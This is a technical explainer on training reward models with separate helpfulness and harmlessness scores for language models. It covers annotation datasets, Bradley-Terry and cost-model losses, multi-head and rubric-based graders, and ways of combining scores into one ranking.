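The best direct comparison of separate and combined labels comes from *Safe RLHF*, which used the BeaverTails annotation method. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of harmlessness comparisons when they judged the two goals separately, but on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference.

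This may be because people weigh helpfulness and safety differently. Two people may both think that the full answer about paracetamol is more helpful and the careful answer is safer, but still disagree about which is better overall.

All three figures are low for a choice between two options. If guessing produces 50% agreement, the separate questions had 38% and 33% of the possible agreement above chance, and the overall question had 23%. The helpfulness result is clearer evidence than the harmlessness result, because the rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones settles some harmlessness comparisons in advance, which may have raised agreement by itself.

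Agreement figures for PKU-SafeRLHF are much higher, but they measure something different. Crowdworkers, who saw GPT-4's suggested labels and its reasons for them before deciding, agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the project's researchers 83.8% of the time. GPT-4 also ran the first round of quality checks, and crowdworkers had to redo any batch with a pass rate below 80%. Some of the agreement may therefore come from people following GPT-4's suggestions.

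### Grades from people

Annotators can also grade each response instead of choosing between two. Nvidia's HelpSteer (2023) contains about 37,000 responses with grades from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 uses the same five attributes. Its grades have roughly these meanings for helpfulness and verbosity:

| Grade | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
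| 4 | Does everything the user wanted | Very long, with extra detail |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, with room to improve | Fairly long |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | Neither long nor short for the request |
| 1 | Mostly misses the request, but has some use | Fairly short |
| 0 | Not useful at all | As concise as possible |

The correctness scale runs from completely wrong to fully accurate with nothing important missing. The coherence scale runs from unintelligible to perfectly clear, and the complexity scale from language a child could understand to language that requires expert knowledge. Higher grades for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mean a better response, but grades for complexity and verbosity only describe the response and don't measure its quality.

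*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. At least three people graded each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. The original HelpSteer had one grader per response.

The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and improved quality control, then to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. Part of this increase came from selection. They kept the three grades that agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and discarded responses whose helpfulness grades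 still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

The five attributes overlap to very different degrees. This table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is no linear relationship:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
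| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943. They therefore share about 89% of their variance, so a separate correctness score adds little information. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in the newer data because stronger models write coherently almost every time. Verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness, which makes it more useful as a separate score. A reward model that learns to recognise length can more easily avoid treating it as a sign of quality.

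Neither dataset has a harmlessness grade. HelpSteer2 annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content, but their grades do not measure how harmful a response is. In the paracetamol example, the full answer might lose a point for correctness because it leaves out an important warning. An answer could lose the same point for a harmless omission, so the grade would not identify the danger. A developer who wants both scores must combine HelpSteer2 with a separate source of harmlessness labels.

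### What is lost when grades become pairs

Developers often convert grades to preference pairs so that they can train with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose annotators using a scale from 1 to 5 give two responses to one prompt grades of 1 and 5, and two responses to another prompt grades of 2 and 3. Both pairs get the same label, "the second response is better".

Now suppose a reward model gives the two responses scores of 2.5 and 3.5 in both cases. The Bradley-Terry loss sees a gap of 1 each time. The squared error, which adds up the squared differences between scores and grades, distinguishes the two cases:

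| Grades | Preference label | Bradley-Terry loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Second is better | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | Second is better | 0.31 | 0.5 |

Training on the pairs pushes the scores apart equally in both cases. Training on the grades pushes the scores in the first case much further apart. In the second, it lowers both scores by half a point without changing the gap between them, which is already correct.

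The conversion also discards the overall level, since grades of 1 and 2 produce the same label as grades of 4 and 5.

Converting ratings to pairs helps when annotators use the scale differently, because two people's preferences can match even if one grades everything a point lower. But a small difference in ratings may be noise. Another annotator could easily reverse a 2 and a 3, yet after the conversion this preference counts as much as a clear one between 1 and 5.

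### Labels from a language model

Language models can produce labels much more cheaply than people can. UltraFeedback (2023) contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by a variety of models. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Like HelpSteer, UltraFeedback has no separate grade for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues point out that model providers often forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so companies may be legally unable to train on such data.

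Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a model to label harmlessness and people to label helpfulness. For harmlessness, one model wrote two responses to a red-teaming prompt. A second model read the prompt, the responses and a principle drawn at random from a list, then chose the response that fitted the principle better. Anthropic generated about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with the human helpfulness comparisons.

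These labels could be probabilities instead of simple choices. If the labelling model gave one response a 90% chance of being better, the reward model trained towards 90%. A probability keeps some of the information that a simple choice discards, but it measures the labelling model's confidence, not the severity of the harm. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

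The choice of principles strongly affects what a reward model learns from AI labels. In a follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic trained reward models on AI labels for specific undesirable traits, such as a desire for power. Larger versions of these models were less accurate on 500 harmlessness comparisons on which all four crowdworkers had agreed. On a broader test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the models did notably worse than a reward model trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Labels that target one kind of harm may therefore be a poor substitute for general harmlessness labels.

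A model can also combine the two goals into a single label before a reward model is trained. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to choose the more harmless response, and to consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. In the paracetamol example, a model that rated the careful answer as even slightly riskier than the refusal would have to choose the refusal. The label would not show how much helpfulness was lost.

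### Newer datasets and continued use of the old ones

Large preference datasets from 2025 have mostly added size and variety rather than separate harmlessness labels. HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2, has over 40,000 human comparisons, including some for tasks in science, programming and several languages. It uses an overall preference between responses, as does the much larger collection behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

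Research that needs a harmlessness label still often uses the older datasets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF and 10,000 examples sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF. But Wang and colleagues warned in 2024 that HH-RLHF had become less relevant for training the best-aligned models. Its responses come from 2022 models, so a reward model trained on them may learn little about distinguishing between two good modern responses.

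Some newer methods also discard some of the information that annotators provided in these datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) trains its safety scorer on PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels, which run from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe harm). *CleanRM* (2026) starts from the same four levels but merges them into two classes. If the split is between safe and unsafe, for instance, foul language and a plan for a terrorist attack receive the same label.

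## How is a reward model with several scores trained?

The right design depends largely on the available labels. With a set of comparisons for each goal, a developer can train a separate Bradley-Terry model on each set. If every response is also labeled safe or unsafe, the harmlessness model can learn a scale on which zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Grades suit a single model with several heads. A developer who has only a written list of criteria can use a language model to grade responses against it.

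### Two separate models

In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistant, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its annotators followed different guidelines for each. For each pair of responses, they chose the better one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

Meta started both reward models from a version of the chat model so that each would have the same knowledge as the model it scored. Without that knowledge, a reward model might give high scores to invented facts. Engineers replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then trained on the comparisons for only one pass, because longer training could lead to overfitting.

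To make use of the four levels of preference, Meta added a margin *m* to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is large when the annotator saw a clear difference and small when the responses were nearly equal. If the chosen response scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin could make the Helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. The margin also changes what the scores mean, because a gap of 1 no longer means that people would choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

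The two models had separate weights but shared some training data. The Helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, which Meta sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The Safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons, including Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety data. A model trained only to detect harm has little basis for ranking two harmless responses.

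Meta tested both models on held-out comparisons for both goals:

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own goal, and Meta suggested that the tension between the goals might make them harder for a single model to learn. On Meta's data, the Helpfulness model trailed the Safety model by less than two points on safety, while the Safety model trailed by seven points on helpfulness. The training data probably explains much of this difference, since the Helpfulness model was trained on far more data from outside its own goal. At least by average accuracy on the two Meta test sets, the benefit of a second model was small. Using the Helpfulness model for everything would have given 63.0%, compared with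 63.9% for the two specialists.

These figures look low because many of the pairs were close to ties. When annotators marked the winner as significantly better, the Safety model got 94.3% of the safety pairs right and the Helpfulness model got 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs right. When they marked it as only negligibly better, each model got about 55% right.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

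*Safe RLHF* uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for its helpfulness model. Its cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as harmful or safe.

The method turns each safety label into another comparison. Imagine a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and set its cost *C* to 0. Nobody needs to write this response. Since a higher cost means more harm, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a real response *y* is more harmful than $y_0$:

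$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

If the annotators labelled *y* harmful, training should make this probability high, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(C(x,y))$. If they labelled it safe, then $y_0$ is the more harmful of the two. The probability of that is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(-C(x,y))$. Writing *s* = +1 for a harmful response and *s* = −1 for a safe one covers both cases. The full loss adds these two terms to the usual loss for the pair:

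$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful response. Suppose it is harmful and has a cost of 1.5, while $y_2$ is safe and has a cost of −0.5. The middle column below gives the loss for this pair. The last column gives the loss if the model adds 1 to both costs.

| Part of the loss | Costs 1.5 and −0.5 | Costs 2.5 and 0.5 |
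|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two responses | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label of the harmful response | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Label of the safe response | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.18 |

The comparison can't distinguish the two cases because the gap is 2 in both, but the labels can. After the shift, the safe response is on the wrong side of zero, and its part of the loss doubles. Training with the labels therefore sets the zero point, which ordinary preference pairs don't determine.

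The labels also make each cost interpretable without comparing it to another. A cost of 1.5 means a predicted 82% chance that annotators will call the response harmful. Like the gap between two harmlessness scores, a cost reflects how reliably people agree rather than how severe the harm is.

The method needs comparisons as well as labels because the labels mark the boundary but can't rank two responses on the same side of it. In the first of *Safe RLHF*'s three rounds of data collection, both responses had the same label in about 85% of the pairs. The researchers also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and the resulting policy's harmlessness improved much less.

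After the three rounds, the team trained a final helpfulness model and a final cost model on data from all three. The helpfulness model ranked 73.95% of test pairs correctly. The cost model ranked 70.44% correctly and gave 85.83% of responses a score with the correct sign.

In the first round, the cost model classified 95.62% of responses correctly, and about half of the responses collected were safe. In the third round, its accuracy was 85.88%, but the policy had improved by then and about 89% of the responses were safe. If the test set had the same mix, a model that called every response safe would have scored higher than the cost model. Developers should therefore check how many harmful responses a cost model misses as well as its overall accuracy.

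### One model with many heads

With grades for each objective, a developer can train one model to predict them directly. Each head multiplies the language model's final hidden state *h* by its own list of weights. Training minimises the squared difference between each prediction and the grade:

$$L = \sum_{k \in K(x,y)} \big(w_k \cdot h(x,y) - g_k\big)^2$$

Here, $w_k$ is the list of weights for objective *k*, $g_k$ is the grade, and $K(x,y)$ is the set of objectives for which this response has a grade.

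The regression loss fixes the level of every score as well as the gaps between scores, so a response with a predicted helpfulness of 4 on one prompt can be judged better than a response with a 2 on another. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model don't allow that comparison. Wang and colleagues, the Nvidia team behind HelpSteer2, gave this as an advantage of regression when they trained models with five heads in 2024.

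Their results also showed how much the grades matter. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, while the same base model with the same training settings scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had only one annotator per response. On the safety tasks, the scores were 92.8% and 56.8%. Neither dataset has a harmlessness grade, so good helpfulness grades seem to carry a lot of information about harmlessness too.

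### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, went further and combined grades from many datasets. Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads:

| Dataset | Graded responses | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
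| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |

Another 2,400 mathematics examples share UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective.

The datasets use different scales, so the team converted every grade to a number between 0 and 1. For BeaverTails, a safe response counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. The team treated similar objectives from different datasets as separate objectives. For example, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both grade helpfulness, but human annotators graded HelpSteer and GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback, with different instructions.

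No response has all 19 grades, so the loss for a HelpSteer response includes only that dataset's five heads. Developers can therefore add a dataset without grading the old responses on the new dataset's objectives.

ArmoRM took very little computing to train. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model already trained on preference pairs, and froze it. They ran each graded response through the model once, saved the final hidden state, and used linear regression on a CPU to fit the 19 heads, which have only about 78,000 weights in total.

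Because the language model is frozen, fitting all 19 heads together gives the same result as fitting 19 separate regressions, so training one head neither improves nor harms another. Each head can use only what the frozen model already represents, and the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness may have interfered with each other when that model was trained on preference pairs.

Only one of the 19 heads scores harmlessness, and about 5% of the graded responses are labeled for it. These labels don't record how serious the harm is, and many of them concern red-teaming questions rather than ordinary requests.

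In a blog post about ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the human grades for one HelpSteer response, a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The last column below shows the average grade in HelpSteer, which Wang and colleagues calculated when they introduced HelpSteer2.

| Attribute | Human grade | ArmoRM's prediction | Average grade in HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
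| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 | 1.53 |

Every prediction is closer to the dataset's average than to the human grade, and guessing the average each time would have given a slightly smaller squared error. This illustrates that, under squared error, a model with little evidence about a grade does best by predicting something near the average, though one response can't show how good the heads are in general. A developer should therefore compare each head with always guessing the average before relying on that head.

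With a gating network to weight its heads, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. On the safety tasks, it scored 92.2%, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model.

### Should the heads learn together?

*Pragma-VL* tested three ways of connecting heads to a model that takes images and text as input. GPT-4o graded each response for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2. It also set each goal's weight for each query, so every response had a weighted score as well.

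- The single design has one head, which predicts the weighted score.
- The sequential design trains a head for each goal, freezes both, and then trains a small network to turn their outputs into the weighted score.
- The parallel design trains heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score at the same time, all from the same language model.

The parallel design's loss combines comparisons and grades:

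$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log \sigma\big(r_w(x,y_c) - r_w(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda \,\lVert r(x,y) - g \rVert^2$$

The training loss combines a Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted score $r_w$ with the squared error over all three scores, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers used pairs with a very large difference in score mainly for the Bradley-Terry loss and a balanced sample of the remaining data for the squared error.

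They then measured how often each design ranked a pair in the same order as GPT-4o's labels. These results are for pairs whose labels differ by at least 2 points:

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

*Pragma-VL* attributes the sequential design's weaker result to errors in the first two heads that carry over into the final score. Those errors can't fully explain it, because on pairs that differ by at least 4 points, the sequential heads got 96.5% right for helpfulness and 98.2% for harmlessness, but the weighted score got 86.8%. A more likely cause is that the final network receives only the two scores. The right weights depend on the query, and the scores contain little information about whether it was a dangerous request or a homework question. In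 the parallel design, the head for the weighted score can get that information from the language model's hidden state.

The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to combine scores than about how to learn them. It also leaves out close pairs and uses labels from GPT-4o, so high accuracy means agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear cases.

*Pragma-VL* also gives a mathematical argument that the parallel design should have the lowest error. When the grades for two objectives are related, data about one helps to estimate the other, and joint training can use this. But the argument concerns ideal statistical estimates, so it does not rule out the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova found in small models, where the two objectives may compete for limited capacity.

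### Language models that grade each criterion

A developer can also get several scores by giving a language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and asking it to judge a response on each one. The model can judge the criteria one at a time or all in one pass, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They first used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into 329 rubric items. Each has a definition, a scoring scale, grading guidance, and the passage it comes from. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

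They revised the items until each one described a single behaviour and a higher score always meant more of it. For example, excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items, because on a single scale the best feedback would be in the middle, and no single weight could reward it. The guidance also covers items that don't apply to a response, so that a factual answer doesn't lose points for failing to criticise anything.

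Some behaviours can't be identified from a single response. An assistant that agrees with a user may be flattering them, or the user may be right. To grade sycophancy, the method removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates new responses, and asks the grader whether the substance has changed.

The next step was to decide how much each item should count. Gaebler and colleagues worked with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote several responses to every prompt, graded them on the rubric, and separately ranked them with the constitution as a guide. Many items hardly ever applied to these prompts, so the team used only 89 of them. They then fitted one weight $\beta_k$ to each item's grade $g_k$ so that the total reproduced the rankings as closely as possible:

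$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} \beta_k \, g_k(x,y)$$

ArmoRM's heads learn to turn a hidden state into grades, whereas here the language model supplies the grades and training only has to find 89 weights that turn them into a reward. Each weight belongs to a written criterion, so a developer can read it and change it. The team tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for which the more helpful response was also the less safe one. When they raised the weight on helpfulness and fine-tuned policies with the new reward, the policies became more helpful but also more harmful.

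Gaebler and colleagues checked the rubric reward by comparing its rankings with those of existing reward models. On the helpfulness and harmfulness prompts, the versions built with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the existing models about as often as those models agreed with one another. The version built with GPT-OSS agreed less often, and agreement was lower on the other tests.

This is fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because models can agree and all be wrong. The same language model also wrote, graded and ranked the responses, so a gap in its knowledge could affect every step. A model that hasn't learned that cold remedies often contain paracetamol might give the full answer a perfect safety grade and rank it first, and fitting the weights would not expose the mistake.

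### Fixed questions and summed points

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) scores responses using 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, without fitting any weights. Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers edited them lightly. Forty-two are yes-or-no gates that catch clear violations, such as slurs. The others have letter-grade answers, which become numbers from 1 for an A to −1 for an F.

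The questions come in 40 small groups. A group's score is its lowest grade, or −1 if the response fails a gate. For example, a response that gets an A and a C in one group scores 0.1 for that group, the value of a C. A response therefore can't make up for one serious fault with several good grades in the same group. Averaging the group scores under each principle gives separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

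Dineen and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training as the grader. Safety-trained models often refuse to judge harmful material, which is the material that matters most when grading harmlessness.

Other methods assign points to each criterion and add up the points for those that the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends larger weights for more important criteria, along with negative criteria for common or dangerous mistakes. A weighted sum still loses information because responses that meet different criteria can have the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

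Their alternative comes from the theory of educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates good responses from bad ones. In the standard form of this model, a response of quality *q* meets the criterion with probability

$$P(\text{criterion met}) = \sigma\big(a(q-b)\big)$$

A trained network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the method then estimates *q* from which criteria the response meets. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That is a poor assumption for a rubric that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, because a refusal may meet nearly all the harmlessness criteria and hardly any of the helpfulness criteria. A developer could avoid the problem by estimating a separate quality for each goal.

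### Training the grader itself

Smaller language models often struggle to follow a long rubric, so some researchers train them for the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade the same responses, and the median grade on each criterion becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards the smaller grader for formatting its output correctly and matching those labels. The method does not check the grader's written reasoning, so a correct grade may come with a poor explanation.

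*CDRRM* (2026) starts from ordinary preference pairs instead. A large teacher model helps produce rubrics for them, and a smaller model learns to write such rubrics. A judge model then learns from the teacher's explanations of why one response is better under the rubric. This approach can reuse existing preference data, but if a preference label is wrong, the rubric will be written to justify the wrong choice.

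### Cost and accuracy compared with heads

Graders take far more compute to run than heads. Dineen and colleagues calculate the number of grader calls in each training update by multiplying the number of questions, the number of responses per prompt and the number of prompts. They used 167 questions, 5 responses per prompt and 16 prompts, which gives 13,360 calls per update and more than 1.3 million over 100 updates. The real number may be up to twice as high, because the policy writes a draft and a revision and the grader scores both. A model with heads could score the same 80 responses in 80 runs, regardless of the number of objectives.

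Newer graders are much faster. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) reports 28 seconds for 100 samples with a model of 8 billion parameters. An earlier rubric grader of the same size took 105 seconds, and graders that reason at length took 171 to 260 seconds. Many of the figures for the slower models come from another paper, so hardware may explain part of the difference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 33.5 seconds for a system in which one model writes a short rubric and another applies it. Neither test included a model with heads, which would have a speed advantage because it only reads the response and writes nothing.

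In 2024, models with scoring heads were also more accurate than language models that write grades. On RewardBench's main tasks, ArmoRM, which uses heads, got 90.8%, a GPT-4 judge got 85.9%, and Prometheus 2, an open model trained to write grades, got 75.3%. On the safety tasks, the three got 92.2%, 87.2% and 83.5%. But today's language models are much stronger than those judges, so these results are weak evidence of how a current one would compare.

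More recent work often favours rubrics. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that single-score reward models lose a lot of accuracy on difficult pairs, while its rubric-based grader is more stable. But this comparison with single-score models can't show whether rubrics also beat a model with a separate head for each objective.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model grader with a reward model trained on preference pairs made from its grades, using one set of tasks in Chinese law. The grader judged whether each response correctly covered the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. Each scorer then chose among responses from five models, whose average score was 49.6. The responses the grader chose averaged 60.3, and those the reward model chose averaged 66.3.

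The trained model's lead came almost entirely from two of the five tasks. On one of them, it scored 59.2 and the grader scored 39.4. Cai and colleagues note that rubric scores often tie even when responses differ in quality, which may explain why a model trained on the grades did better than the grader. An existing general-purpose reward model scored higher than both, at 68.0, so a detailed rubric for a specialised field does not guarantee a better scorer.

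None of these studies trains heads and a rubric grader on the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so the difference in cost is much better established than any difference in accuracy.

### What each design needs

| Design | Labels | Computing for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Two Bradley-Terry models | Preference pairs for each goal | One run of each model |
| Helpfulness model and cost model | Preference pairs for each goal, and a safe or unsafe label for every response | One run of each model |
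| One model with heads | Grades, which can cover different objectives for different responses | One run in total |
| Rubric grader | A written rubric, plus rankings or preference pairs if the developer fits weights or trains the grader | Written judgements, sometimes one for each criterion |

Reward models trained separately can sometimes be merged, so that only one has to be run. Cai and colleagues trained three reward models from the same starting point, for style, legal content and reasoning, then added the three sets of weight changes together to make a single model. On legal content, the merged model was almost as good as the specialist (65.8 against 66.3), but on style, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.8%. Nobody in this group of studies has tried this with helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict more directly than style and content do.

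Developers can also use an expensive grader once to label a dataset, then train a cheaper scorer on its judgements. *LexReward* does this with its rubrics and *Pragma-VL* with GPT-4o's grades. The cost of grading then depends on the size of the dataset, not on how long the policy trains. However, the cheaper scorer also learns the grader's mistakes, and it doesn't give a written verdict on each criterion that might help someone find them.

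## How do several scores become one ranking of candidate responses?

Whichever design produces the scores, a developer who wants the best of several responses has to turn those scores into a ranking. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to a fairly risky question on helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A is a full answer, B is a careful answer, and C is a refusal. The last four columns of this table show ways to combine their scores, which are invented. The first three use different pairs of weights, with the weight on helpfulness listed first, and the fourth multiplies the two scores.

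| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | **0.76** | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.76 | **0.48** |
| C | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.28 | **0.80** | 0.10 |

A scalarization is a rule that turns several scores into one number. Weighting the scores equally or multiplying them puts B first, weighting helpfulness heavily puts A first, and weighting harmlessness heavily puts C first. Two developers who use the same reward model but different scalarizations could therefore keep different responses.

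### Responses that win outright

A developer doesn't need weights to rank two responses when one beats the other on both goals. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which one candidate Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. A fourth response with scores of 0.50 and 0.70 would not be on the front, because B beats it on both goals, and any rule that rewards both scores would rank it below B.

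Dominance needs no weights, but it often leaves responses unranked. It can't order A, B and C, because in each pair the more helpful response is the less harmless one. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found this kind of conflict in more than half of the comparisons in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, which has no harmlessness grade, the share was lower but still above 10%, and it rose as the number of objectives increased from three to five. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the reward models for two dialogue objectives also systematically ordered pairs of responses differently.

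Many BeaverTails questions come from red-teaming conversations, so ordinary requests probably produce fewer conflicts. But a developer will often have several responses on the front and need another way to choose between them.

### Fixed weights

The simplest scalarization multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = w \cdot r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w) \cdot r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)$$

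In the example, A ranks first if *w* is above about 0.67, C if it is below about 0.26, and B in between, so the developer doesn't need an exact weight to choose B.

Fixed weights make helpfulness and harmlessness trade off at a constant rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness, whether the response is almost perfectly safe or already dangerous. Most people would probably accept this trade more readily when the response is almost perfectly safe.

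A weighted sum can also rank a reasonable compromise below another response whatever the weights are. Suppose the developer had sampled a weaker careful answer, with scores of 0.45 and 0.50, instead of B. Neither A nor C dominates it, but A has a higher total whenever *w* is above 0.40, and C has a higher total whenever *w* is below about 0.58, so at least one of them always ranks above it. Multiplying the scores would rank the compromise first, with 0.23 against 0.18 for A and 0.10 for C.

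### Matching the scales

Weights mean little unless the scores use comparable scales, but giving both scores the same range isn't enough. Suppose a more cautious harmlessness scorer gave A, B and C scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.83. The order and the 0-to-1 range are the same as before, but A would now win with equal weights because the harmlessness scores differ so little that helpfulness decides the ranking.

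*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in language models that grade responses against a rubric. The paper defined a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it minus its average score when a response doesn't. A criterion's influence on the total is its weight multiplied by its gain. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the average gain was about 22 and the standard deviation about 9, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal influence.

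Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in which every pair was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. They got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

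In the experiment, the correct ranking orders responses by how many criteria each one meets. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to stop a noisy or extreme score from dominating a total. A developer can't use it to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness, because every criterion counts the same.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the scores makes it hard for a high score to make up for a very low one. A's combined score is only one fifth of its helpfulness score because its harmlessness is 0.20. C's harmlessness is nearly perfect, but its combined score is still below 0.10 because its helpfulness is only 0.10.

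OpenAI used this rule to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

$$R(x,y) = h(x,y) \cdot s(x,y)$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation falls in between. A severe violation therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is.

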